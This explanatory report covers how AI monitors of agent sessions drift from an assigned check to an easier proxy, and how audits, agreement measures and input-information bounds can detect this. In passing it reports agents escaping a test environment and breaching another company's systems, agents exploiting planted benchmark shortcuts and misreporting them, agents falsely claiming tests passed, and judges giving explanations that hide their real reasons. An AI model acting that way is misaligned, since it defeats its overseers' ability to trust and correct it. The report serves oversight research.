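# Goal drift in AI monitors: how an easier check replaces the one assigned, and how to catch it

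## What a monitor is asked to check, and what an easier check looks like

An AI monitor is a system, usually a language model, that reads what another AI did and decides whether to flag it. Developers mostly use monitors on agents, language models that work through a task in many steps, editing files and running programs as they go. The operator gives the monitor something specific to look for, such as an attempt to leave a test environment or a false statement about finished work. Goal drift in a monitor is a gradual shift from that check to an easier one that gives the same answer in nearly every case anyone looks at. Most of the monitor's verdicts are still right, but it goes wrong in the cases where the two checks give different answers.

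In this report, "goal" describes how a monitor behaves and implies nothing about what, if anything, it wants. A monitor keeps to its goal when its verdicts depend on the fact it was assigned to check, so that a change in the fact changes the verdict.

### What goes in and what comes out

In the simplest arrangement, a monitor receives a prompt and answers yes or no. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 3,010 cases for testing monitors, gave each monitor a task request and the solution or record of steps a model had produced, and asked whether that output contained misbehaviour. In a second format, a monitor that answered yes also had to quote its evidence. The written instructions for such a decision are called a rubric, and a language model that scores or compares outputs by a rubric is called a judge; monitoring is one use of a judge. Some monitors return a score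 instead, and the operator picks a cutoff, the level of suspicion at which the monitor flags.

The record may include a model's reasoning as well as its actions, because many models write out their reasoning (their "chain of thought") before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring that reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, though researchers worry that changes in training could undermine it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's own system starts with probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through a full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

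An offline monitor reads a session after the agent has acted, so it can report damage but not prevent it. A real-time monitor can stop an action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a real-time classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, for agents that try to break out of a testing environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

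### Why AI does the watching, and how much of it there is

AI is used to monitor other AI because there is often too much text for people to read. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reading one million tokens at an ordinary pace takes more than a working week. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that METR's team handed much of the reading to AI, spent roughly $400,000 on it, and still doubted how far to trust what the AI had told them.

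That was one incident, and a specialist team handled it. For everyday work, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) points to the cost of keeping detailed logs and to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Even AI review is expensive if a capable model reads everything. Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share it flagged.

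People see very little of what agents do, and software selects what they see. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main form of oversight for agents that developers run internally, and notes that developers often build those monitors from their own internal models.

The laboratories' latest disclosures give some idea of the scale:

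- OpenAI monitors every frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation, along with internal use of its coding agent Codex, as Business Today reports. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison of the three companies' disclosures up to 30 October, dates OpenAI's description to the day before.
- Anthropic's coverage in mid-July depended on the kind of traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog's reading of the company's 186-page document, lists the rates. One monitor read all the extended-thinking output from common agent set-ups. Another read 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and 0.02% of the rest. About 50 sessions a week reached a human reader. At the end of August, Anthropic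 announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.
- Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor over one million coding tasks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*.

These figures can't be compared directly, because one company names categories of work, another gives sampling rates and the third gives a total. Coverage is also incomplete. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its own risk rating all occurred in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%. OpenAI's best evidence that its monitoring works is a replay of the Hugging Face incident, in which the new system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company was testing its system on an incident it had already studied. A coverage figure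 measures how much a monitor reads, so even 100% coverage doesn't show which part of that material determines the verdict.

### A monitor for false claims about tests

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 coding sessions a week. In each session, an agent changes a program, may run its tests (small checks that the code does what it should), and ends with a message to whoever set the task. The monitor must flag any session where the agent says the tests passed but the log shows no passing run on the final code.

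The criterion is the fact that the operator assigned the monitor to check, in this case that the tests passed after the last edit to the code. To check it, the monitor has to find the agent's claim, find the last edit, and then look for a passing run after that edit. An earlier pass doesn't count, even if the agent changed only one line afterwards. In a long session, the edit and the run may be thousands of lines apart in the log, with several failed runs in between.

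Suppose that 100 of the week's sessions are violations. The closing message is vague in 80 of them ("tests are looking good now") and confident in the other 20 ("All 36 tests pass"). For simplicity, no compliant session has a vague closing message.

A proxy is an easier check that usually gives the same result as the criterion. Here the proxy is "flag vague closing messages", which the monitor can apply by reading only the last few lines of the session, without reading the log.

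| Sessions | Number per week | Verdict by the criterion | Verdict by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, vague closing message | 80 | Flag | Flag |
| False claim, confident closing message | 20 | Flag | Pass |
| No false claim | 9,900 | Pass | Pass |

The two rules give the same verdict on 9,980 sessions and different verdicts on the remaining 20, or one session in 500. Only these disagreement cases can show whether a monitor applies the criterion or the proxy.

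The proxy does so well because an agent that has skipped its last test run may well write about the tests loosely. The closing message is also the part of the session written for a reader, and people rely on it too. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, an account of an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, describes human reviewers who receive an agent's code along with the agent's write-up and tend to accept the write-up.

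Engineers sometimes choose a proxy on purpose, as they often do for a light first check over all traffic. This is fine as long as everyone knows what the check leaves out. It becomes a problem when people mistake verdicts on closing messages for verdicts on test runs. Substitution is the state in which the monitor's verdicts depend on a proxy instead of the criterion, and drift is a gradual move towards that state.

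Substitution differs from a high error rate in which violations the monitor misses. A careless monitor that does consult the log might also catch 80 of the 100 violations, but its 20 misses would be scattered among vague and confident messages. The substituted monitor misses all 20 violations with confident messages and no others. If a new version of the coding agent wrote confident messages for half of its false claims, the careless monitor would still catch about 80 in 100, but the substituted monitor would catch only 50, even though it hadn't changed.

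### Scoring the verdicts

A miss is a violation that the monitor passes. A false alarm is a compliant case that it flags. Yang and colleagues turn each into a rate within its own group of cases:

miss rate = missed violations ÷ all violations

false-alarm rate = flagged compliant cases ÷ all compliant cases

The catch rate is one minus the miss rate, and the pass rate on compliant cases is one minus the false-alarm rate. A monitor that applies the proxy perfectly has a miss rate of 20 ÷ 100, or 20%, and a false-alarm rate of 0 ÷ 9,900, or 0%.

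Neither rate means much alone. A monitor that flags every session misses nothing, and one that flags no session never raises a false alarm. Two common measures combine them. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the catch rate and the pass rate on compliant cases. Informedness is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the proxy monitor:

balanced accuracy = (0.80 + 1.00) ÷ 2 = 0.90

informedness = 0.80 − 0 = 0.80

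Balanced accuracy and informedness contain the same information, because balanced accuracy is always (1 + informedness) ÷ 2, but they give different scores to a monitor with no skill. A monitor that flags everything, one that flags nothing and one that tosses a coin all score 0.5 on balanced accuracy and 0 on informedness (on average, for the coin). Neither measure depends on how common violations are, as long as the monitor flags the same share of violations and the same share of compliant sessions. This is useful when 99 sessions in 100 are compliant.

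Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors and found a consistent trade-off between misses and false alarms. An operator who wants fewer misses can lower the cutoff and accept more false alarms, but this does little for a monitor that scores the proxy. If it scores each session by how vague the closing message is, and the 20 confident false claims read just like the confident true ones, any cutoff low enough to flag those 20 also flags all 9,900 compliant sessions. The information that separates them is in the log, which the score does not use.

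The example makes the proxy monitor look more accurate than it would be in practice, because it leaves out honest agents who write vague messages after a good test run. Real deployments would have plenty of these, and the proxy monitor would flag them. A reviewer who opened those sessions would find the passing run and might wonder what the monitor had been reading. In the example, every flag the proxy monitor raises is correct, so the reviewer doesn't get that clue.

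### How a monitor comes to rest on the easier check

There are three routes. The change can be in the model's learned parameters, the text it is given, or the system people have built around it.

A monitor can start substituting an easier check during training. If every violation in the training examples ends in a vague message, and no compliant example does, then checking for a vague message produces the same labels as checking for a violation, so the labels give no advantage to learning the harder check. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 153,581 examples of behaviour with known labels, and it improved mostly on kinds of misbehaviour that resembled the training data. This result is consistent with substitution but doesn't prove it. The model may have learned surface features of those examples, or it may have been too small to detect subtler kinds of misbehaviour,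 and scores on new categories can't distinguish the two explanations.

A monitor can also start out applying the criterion and stop doing so during a long run. This is the case closest to the experiments that gave "goal drift" its name, which followed agents over many steps towards an assigned goal. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, but its context, the text it has in front of it when it produces the next verdict, grows. After hundreds of sessions in one run, that context may contain a long list of the monitor's own earlier flags, most of them on sessions with vague endings, while the original instruction lies far back. Later verdicts could then follow the pattern in those flags instead of the instruction. A test on single short sessions would miss this problem because each session starts without the earlier flags.

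The last way an easier check can replace the assigned one is through revisions that each seem sensible to the person making them. Someone might shorten the logs to save money but keep the closing message, or rewrite the rubric to reduce false alarms. The analysis that Help Net Security describes gives similar examples, in which teams trim monitoring rules that never flagged anything real, leave a system prompt unchanged after a model upgrade, or let a monitor keep grading a new model by rules written for the old one. The analysis is based on public descriptions of how the laboratories operate, so it identifies ways oversight could weaken but doesn't measure how often it does.

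Human corrections can also push a monitor toward the easier check. Anthropic found that its reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments as false positives. In the running example, a hurried reviewer who reads "All 36 tests pass" and dismisses the flag mislabels exactly the kind of session where the criterion and the proxy give different results. If the team then adjusts the monitor to agree with its reviewers, it teaches the monitor to pass those 20 sessions.

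## Why accuracy, agreement and alert counts do not reveal the change

To check whether a monitor still applies the criterion, a team will usually look at what it already collects: accuracy on labelled cases, agreement with a second judge, the weekly number of alerts, and the monitor's written reasons. The monitor in the running example, which flags vague closing messages, can look fine on all of these. Its accuracy is 99.8% and all 80 of its alerts are correct, but it misses a fifth of the violations.

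The accuracy figure is high mainly because violations are rare. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 99%.

### What a random audit finds

Suppose the team draws 200 of the week's sessions at random, and a reviewer reads each log and compares it with the monitor's verdict. Each session has a 0.2% chance of being a disagreement case. The probability that the audit contains no such case is

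0.998^200 ≈ 0.67

Two audits in three would therefore find nothing wrong. For a 95% chance of catching at least one disagreement case, the team needs a sample of n sessions such that 0.998^n = 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.998 ≈ 1,500

The number of sessions to audit is roughly 3 divided by the share of sessions on which the proxy and the criterion disagree. If they disagreed a tenth as often, the audit would have to be ten times as large. Auditing 1,500 sessions would take 30 weeks at 50 a week, which is roughly the number that reached a human reader at Anthropic in mid-July.

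Auditing only the alerts would never reveal the problem, because every alert is correct. Sampling only the sessions that the monitor passed barely improves the odds of finding a disagreement case, since there are 20 among 9,920, which is still about one in 500. Planting known violations among the real sessions avoids the wait for a rare one to turn up.

A reviewer who finds misses still has to work out what caused them. An audit of 1,500 sessions turns up three disagreement cases on average. The careless monitor, which reads the log but overlooks a fifth of the violations, would also show about three misses. Only one in five of its misses would have a confident closing message, so the chance that all three do is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Three misses that all have confident closing messages are therefore good evidence of substitution, but the reviewer will only notice the pattern by comparing those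 messages.

This all assumes that the reviewer reads the log. A reviewer who relies on the closing message instead will agree with the monitor on all 20 disagreement cases and report that the audit found no errors.

### What the number of alerts can hide

The monitor raised 100 alerts a week while it applied the criterion, and now it raises 80. Better-behaved agents would produce the same fall, and a team that has just tried to improve its agents has good reason to believe that explanation. The count can also stay level while violations increase. If violations rose to 125 a week with the same mix of vague and confident messages, the proxy monitor would raise 100 alerts, the same number as before the drift.

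A gradual change is even harder to see. If violations occur independently, a weekly count that averages 100 will typically vary by about 10 in either direction, so a decline of one or two alerts a week would be hard to distinguish from normal variation for some time.

Alert counts can also change because agents describe their work differently, even when their actions stay the same. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on a hidden one. In half the runs, the instructions warned against such shortcuts. In 282 matched pairs of runs, one with the warning and one without, the agent exploited the shortcut both times. Another model classified how the agents had described their work, and 238 of the pairs had usable labels. With the warning, the share of runs that presented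 the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, while the share that called the method invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. A monitor that looked for admissions would therefore have raised more alerts in the runs with the warning, although the agents exploited the shortcut in both sets.

A low number of false alarms is no more reassuring, because a monitor can raise few of them and still miss an obvious case. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate online content, includes a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Two models flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B, which raised few false alarms, did not. The statement contains no slur or profanity, so a monitor that looked for offensive words would miss it too. One illustrative example can't establish that OLMo-2-7B works that way.

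### Equal scores from different rules

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are labelled cases from the same source as the training data but not used in training. If disagreement cases are rare in that source, they will be just as rare in the test.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same starting model and training data, and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. On held-out sentences, every copy's accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

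McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences where grammar and a shortcut give different answers. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other one. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though both use the same words. Accuracy on swaps of this kind ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A copy that scores 0% answers every item as the shortcut would, yet its held-out score did not distinguish it from the others. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the copies that used grammar and those that relied on shared words sat in separate low-error regions of the space of possible parameters.

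The general name for this is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. Incidental details then determine which model results, such as the random seed, a number that fixes things like the initial weights and the order of examples. The paper reports the problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In each field, models that differed only in such details behaved differently on tests designed to probe a particular ability.

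D'Amour and colleagues separate this from a structural conflict, in which the wrong rule scores better than the right one. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so ignoring them would have made the classifier less accurate.

A monitor's training data can have either problem. If the data contain no cases where the proxy and the criterion give different results, both fit the labels equally well, and chance may decide which one the monitor learns. If hurried reviewers have labelled the 20 confident false claims as compliant, the proxy fits every label and the criterion fits only 99.8% of them, so a team that picks the highest-scoring monitor will pick one that learned the proxy.

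The same pattern has since appeared in models larger than BERT, which is tiny by current standards, and in models closer to monitors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined 25 reward models, which score another model's outputs during training. Their accuracy was similar on familiar data, but their scores diverged on unfamiliar data, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech-recognition model with six random seeds. Word error rates differed between seeds by up to 0.04 percentage points on held-out speech from the training source and by up to 8.57 points on recordings from another source. With an 8-billion-parameter model and three seeds, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

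Using larger models may help somewhat. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much language models' predictions differ across seeds. Only the larger models' predictions grew more alike again late in training. Convergence was also weaker for infrequent words, so size may help less when the problem appears in only one session in 500. Models can also converge on a proxy instead of the assigned check.

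### Why agreement is not validity

A second monitor, even one from a different company, won't reveal the change if both monitors flag vague closing messages. They will agree on all 10,000 sessions and miss the same 20 violations.

In BaitBench, two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each run had exploited the planted shortcut. They agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. Prasad and colleagues also collected 31 human labels and set aside the cases in which the person or either judge was unsure. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of the remaining cases. Their shared verdict matched the human label in 18 of those (78%) and contradicted it in the other five. The team had deliberately concentrated the human labels on difficult runs, so the 78% does not estimate the judges' accuracy in general.

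In BaitBench, the two judges agreed on about 97% of runs in the tasks where exploiting the shortcut produced a large gap between public and hidden scores. They agreed on only 86.4% where the data contained no real pattern and the verdict depended on how much luck to allow for. Both judges saw the hidden-test scores, so much of their agreement may come from relying on them. Those scores are a sound guide in BaitBench because the researchers built the hidden test to expose the shortcut. In a coding session, judges may instead agree because they both rely on the closing message, which may not reveal a shortcut.

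Agreement figures also include some luck. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would agree if each kept its usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa corrects for this, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found that agreeing with people on about 85% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48.

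Kappa doesn't detect substitution, though. In the running example, chance agreement between the monitor and the criterion is 98.2%, because both pass nearly everything, and kappa is 0.89. The careless monitor with 20 scattered misses also has a kappa of 0.89.

Agreement between repeated runs of the same judge is weaker evidence than agreement between different judges. Norman and colleagues ran judges several times on the same items, and two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.992 and 0.988 out of 1 for consistency. Yet both favoured answers by position. Each pair was shown in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but the rates were off by 19.2 and 12.5 percentage points. Repeating a test shows whether a judge applies the same rule each time, so a judge that always preferred the first answer would also score as consistent. Several stronger judges had almost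 no position bias, and the researchers had switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so the figures may not carry over to monitors in use.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn the distinction into two requirements. A valid judge changes its verdict when an edit changes the relevant fact, and keeps it otherwise. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed, after three human annotators had settled which edits made a claim go too far. Verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits, such as a change in word order, so a team that measured only this would have thought the judges were excellent. But verdicts changed under only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Deleting a hedge such as "may" altered the verdict about one time in five.

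Human labels don't necessarily solve the problem, because an easier check can score well against them too. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only the surface form of the answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public test sets. The designers of RewardBench, one of the five, had tried to prevent a bias towards long answers by making sure the preferred answer was never longer than the rejected one. As a result, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs.

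### What a monitor's stated reasons are worth

Operators often ask a monitor to explain its verdict, but the explanation can describe the session correctly without giving the real reason for the verdict. For each of its 80 alerts, the proxy monitor could write, "The agent says the tests passed, but the log shows no passing run after the last edit." A reviewer who checked the log would find this true every time, even though the monitor flagged each session because of a vague closing message. Explanations of passed sessions might reveal more, but monitors often don't have to justify a pass, as in Yang and colleagues' evidence-quoting format.

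Researchers can test an AI judge's stated reasons by changing something irrelevant and seeing whether the verdict changes. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave judges pairs of answers with made-up dates, one labelled 1950 and the other 2025. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. GPT-4o explained its choices in terms of qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned the dates.

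Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges. On factual questions, four of them never mentioned the date. The other two, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned it in 46% and 57% of their explanations, and their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 percentage points. On creative writing, the same two models almost stopped mentioning it, though it still affected their choices. These judges are older models that wrote brief justifications, but reasoning models have shown the same problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which they seldom disclosed a hint in the prompt, even when it had clearly influenced the answer.

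*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reasonably objects that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so silence alone doesn't prove that an explanation is false. Counting how often models admit to using a hint is also error-prone, since a model may repeat the hint only to reject it. In that study, one judge agreed with human annotators on 80% of cases, but the annotators saw an admission in only 36% of the explanations it marked as admissions.

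The objection limits what anyone can conclude from something the explanation leaves out, but it does not make the explanation good evidence of what the verdict depended on. In the label-swapping experiments, that evidence came from swapping the labels.

Having another model check the explanations adds little, at least when it is asked only whether the stated reasons are correct. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges were asked that question about explanations of why a system had denied a request. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but rated a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one only 54% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, one judge scored 97% on the same kind of scale. This second question is about what would change the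 outcome, which an operator also needs to know about a monitor.

### Why the drift that remains is hard to see

Teams correct monitors that go visibly wrong, so the faults that remain tend to be the ones they haven't noticed. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal make this argument about AI systems in general. They imagine developers who repeatedly modify a system that starts out aligned, meaning that it behaves according to its specification. The developers correct any change for the worse that a detector picks up, but the changes it misses accumulate over many rounds. They hypothesise that the system will generally end up misaligned, even though every round selected for good behaviour, because the measures used for selection were fixed and imperfect.

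Suppose a monitor has started applying a different rule from the one it was assigned, and the team will notice if an audit of 200 random sessions contains at least one wrong verdict.

| Share of sessions on which the rule differs from the criterion | Chance of passing one audit | Chance of passing ten audits, each with new sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | Almost nil |
| 0.2% (the vague-message proxy) | 67% | 2% |
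| 0.02% | 96% | 67% |

Audits catch crude substitutions quickly but can miss close ones. Still, the last column is more encouraging than the argument suggests, because ten careful audits would very probably expose the running example's proxy if each one draws new sessions. If the team reruns the same 200 sessions after every revision, and they happen to contain no disagreement case, the proxy will pass every time.

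Clymer and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own hypothesis. The hypothesis depends on alignment being a very specific state that random changes are likely to disturb, but hidden misalignment is a very specific state too. Drift from one to the other therefore needs a reason for changes to go that way more often than back. They suggest that there may be many more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned, and note that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of selection rounds, because selection removed the fastest-drifting agents early. Their small experiment on real models was inconclusive, and they judge the hypothesis "probably false" for current language-model agents.

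A monitor's proxy is easier to apply than the criterion, an advantage that a covertly misaligned agent lacks. The monitor therefore tends to drift toward the proxy wherever something rewards the easier check, as when engineers shorten the logs to cut costs, or when training favours the simpler of two rules that fit the data. In training, that reward has to outweigh any penalty from cases where the proxy and the criterion disagree. A monitor can also fail unnoticed more easily because those cases are rare, while a covertly misaligned agent has to keep its behaviour acceptable whenever it is observed.

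There is some indirect evidence that monitors are more likely to replace the assigned check when it takes more effort. In BaitBench, agents exploited the shortcut at a rate of 70.7% on datasets of 100 rows and 47.9% on datasets of 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data make the honest solution easier to find. But one of the three tasks didn't follow this trend, and the agents were trying to improve a score, not acting as monitors, so this is only weak evidence about monitors.

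The difference in effort therefore explains, in some settings but not all, why a monitor would move toward the easier check rather than away from it. A monitor with fixed parameters and unchanged inputs gains nothing by reading less carefully, so drift during a long run would need another cause. Not every criterion has an easier substitute that agrees with it 99.8% of the time. The difference in effort also depends partly on the operator. If the monitor's input included a line giving the times of the last edit and the last passing run, checking the criterion would take about as little work as judging the tone of the closing message.

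## Stating the check and giving the monitor the evidence it needs

Before anyone trains a monitor, the operator has to decide how to word the criterion and what the monitor will read. Vague wording makes the monitor more likely to substitute an easier check, and substitution is unavoidable if the input leaves out a fact the monitor needs to apply the criterion.

### Writing the check down

The operator should start by writing the criterion as a factual claim that can be checked against a record. "The agent was honest about its tests" doesn't qualify, because two careful reviewers with the full log could disagree about it. "The closing message claims that the tests passed, and the log shows no passing run after the last edit to the code" comes much closer. The operator still has to decide whether changing a comment counts as an edit, whether running half the tests counts as a passing run,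 and what to do if the agent deleted a failing test. If these questions stay open, reviewers will answer them differently and produce inconsistent labels.

Such a criterion also makes the monitor easier to test. Yang and colleagues describe the lack of data with fully verifiable labels as a central difficulty in evaluating monitors, since nobody can count the violations a monitor missed without knowing which cases are violations.

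Sometimes a program can establish the fact more reliably than a language model. *OpenComputer* (2026), which builds software environments for testing agents that operate a computer, compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 finished tasks. A program that read the application's exact state agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a language-model judge agreed on 95. The judge often saw only part of a terminal's output and had to infer the rest. In the running example, a short program could find the last edit and the last passing run, so the language model would only have to decide whether the closing message claims that the tests passed.

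But a program checks only what someone has written a rule for. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used eight rules to check an agent at a simulated customer-support desk. The rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two types, which no rule covered.

Next, the operator should list the easier signs that usually accompany a violation, and describe the cases in which each sign gives the wrong answer. For the test-claim monitor, the list might begin like this:

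| Easier sign of a violation | A violation it would pass | A compliant session it would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Vague closing message | "All 36 tests pass", with no run after the last edit | Loose wording after a good run |
| No passing run anywhere in the log | A passing run, followed by one more edit | An agent that says its tests still fail |
| Very few test runs | Ten runs, all before the last edit | A one-line change and a single passing run |

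The last step is to look at exactly what the monitor would receive for each of these disagreement cases. If it receives only the closing message, a false "All 36 tests pass" and a true one are the same text, so the monitor can't tell them apart with any rubric.

### How much the input can settle

Mohammadi's support desk shows how a monitor can seem to work without the evidence it needs. Mohammadi took correct runs and inserted one fault into each. Four of the six types of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, left the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the original, correct runs just as often because it was reading the same text, so the catch rate only reflected how often the judge objected to ordinary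 replies.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a limit that covers this situation and less extreme ones. Let P₀ be the distribution of inputs that a monitor receives from compliant cases, and P₁ the distribution it receives from violations. The total-variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of inputs. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Every monitor then satisfies

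balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

The proof is short. Let A be the set of inputs that the monitor passes. Its pass rate on compliant cases is P₀(A) and its catch rate is 1 − P₁(A), so

balanced accuracy = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

P₀(A) − P₁(A) can't exceed TV, which is the largest value of that difference for any set A. If a monitor decides partly by chance, its score is an average of the scores of monitors that don't, so the same limit applies. The best monitor passes an input when that input is more probable among compliant cases than among violations.

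Xu notes that the inequality is a classical result, but its use as a standard for judging monitors is new. The proof doesn't depend on the monitor's ability, so switching to a more capable model can't raise the limit.

Suppose the monitor in the running example sees only the closing message, and confident false claims read just like confident true ones.

| Closing message | Share of compliant sessions | Share of violations | Difference |
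|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Confident | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

TV is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8

highest possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9

The proxy monitor already scores 0.90, which is the ceiling for this input. A better model, a better rubric or more training would not raise the score, so the input has forced the substitution. If the monitor also receives the full log, no violation has the same input as a compliant session, so TV and the ceiling both rise to 1.

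A shortened log falls in between. Suppose the team shortens the logs to save money, and what remains settles the question in half of the compliant sessions and half of the violations of each kind. Only 10 of the 100 violations now look like compliant sessions, so TV is 0.9 and the ceiling is 0.95.

The ceiling also depends on the agents. If a new version of the coding agent wrote confident messages for half of its false claims, the ceiling for a monitor that sees only the message would drop from 0.9 to 0.75. With the full log it would stay at 1, because the monitor could determine from the log whether a claim is true, whatever the agent writes.

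Operators will rarely know TV for real sessions, because they can't list every possible log with its probability. But they can put a lower limit on it by measuring a monitor's informedness, which is its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate. Informedness equals P₀(A) − P₁(A), so it can't exceed TV. If any monitor scores 0.8, TV is at least 0.8, apart from sampling error. A low score doesn't show that the input is inadequate, since the monitor may be ignoring useful evidence.

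### Three sources of error

A monitor's score can fall short of 1 because the evidence is missing or because the monitor fails to use it. Xu splits the shortfall into three parts:

1 − balanced accuracy = ½ (1 − TV) + ½ (TV − TVₖ) + (½ + ½ TVₖ − balanced accuracy)

Here TVₖ is the largest difference P₀(A) − P₁(A) that a monitor could achieve with its knowledge. The first part is irreducible because the input doesn't contain the answer. The second is a knowledge shortfall, in which the input contains the answer but the monitor lacks a fact needed to recognise it. The last is a utilisation shortfall, in which the monitor has the evidence and the knowledge but still gives the wrong verdict.

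A monitor that judges by tone scores 0.90 in each of the situations below, but each calls for a different remedy.

| Situation | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees only the closing message | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Add the log |
| It sees the log, but the project runs its tests with a command it can't recognise | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Explain the command in the rubric |
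| It sees the log and could recognise a test run, but still judges by tone | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Spell out the check, or train the monitor on it |

The team can't tell from the score which situation it is in. It can rule the first in or out by reviewing the disagreement cases using only the monitor's input, and test for the second by adding the missing fact to the rubric.

### Evidence and instructions

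To measure how much of the available evidence monitors fail to use, Xu built a test with a known TV. A monitor read one exchange from a service shared by several customers and decided whether the reply had leaked another customer's data. The test covered 40 kinds of personal data, each with four interchangeable values. In some leaks, the other customer's value came from the same four as the customer's own, and a random draw decided which value belonged to whom. Leaks and proper replies then looked alike on average, so TV was 0. In other leaks, the value came from a different kind of data, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, so TV was 1.

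The test covered nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With TV at 0 they scored about 50%, which is the best any monitor can do. With TV at 1 they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that looked the value up in a list scored 100%. More capable models did not score noticeably closer to the maximum, though nine models are too few to detect anything but a strong relationship between capability and score.

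Xu first prompted the monitor only to decide whether the session was safe to release, then added a rule to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the field. Across seven of the models, the average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. Where TV was 0, the models stayed at chance, as the bound requires. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the missing instruction, since the models could tell an address from a blood type once told to. Xu does not explain the remaining 16.2 points.

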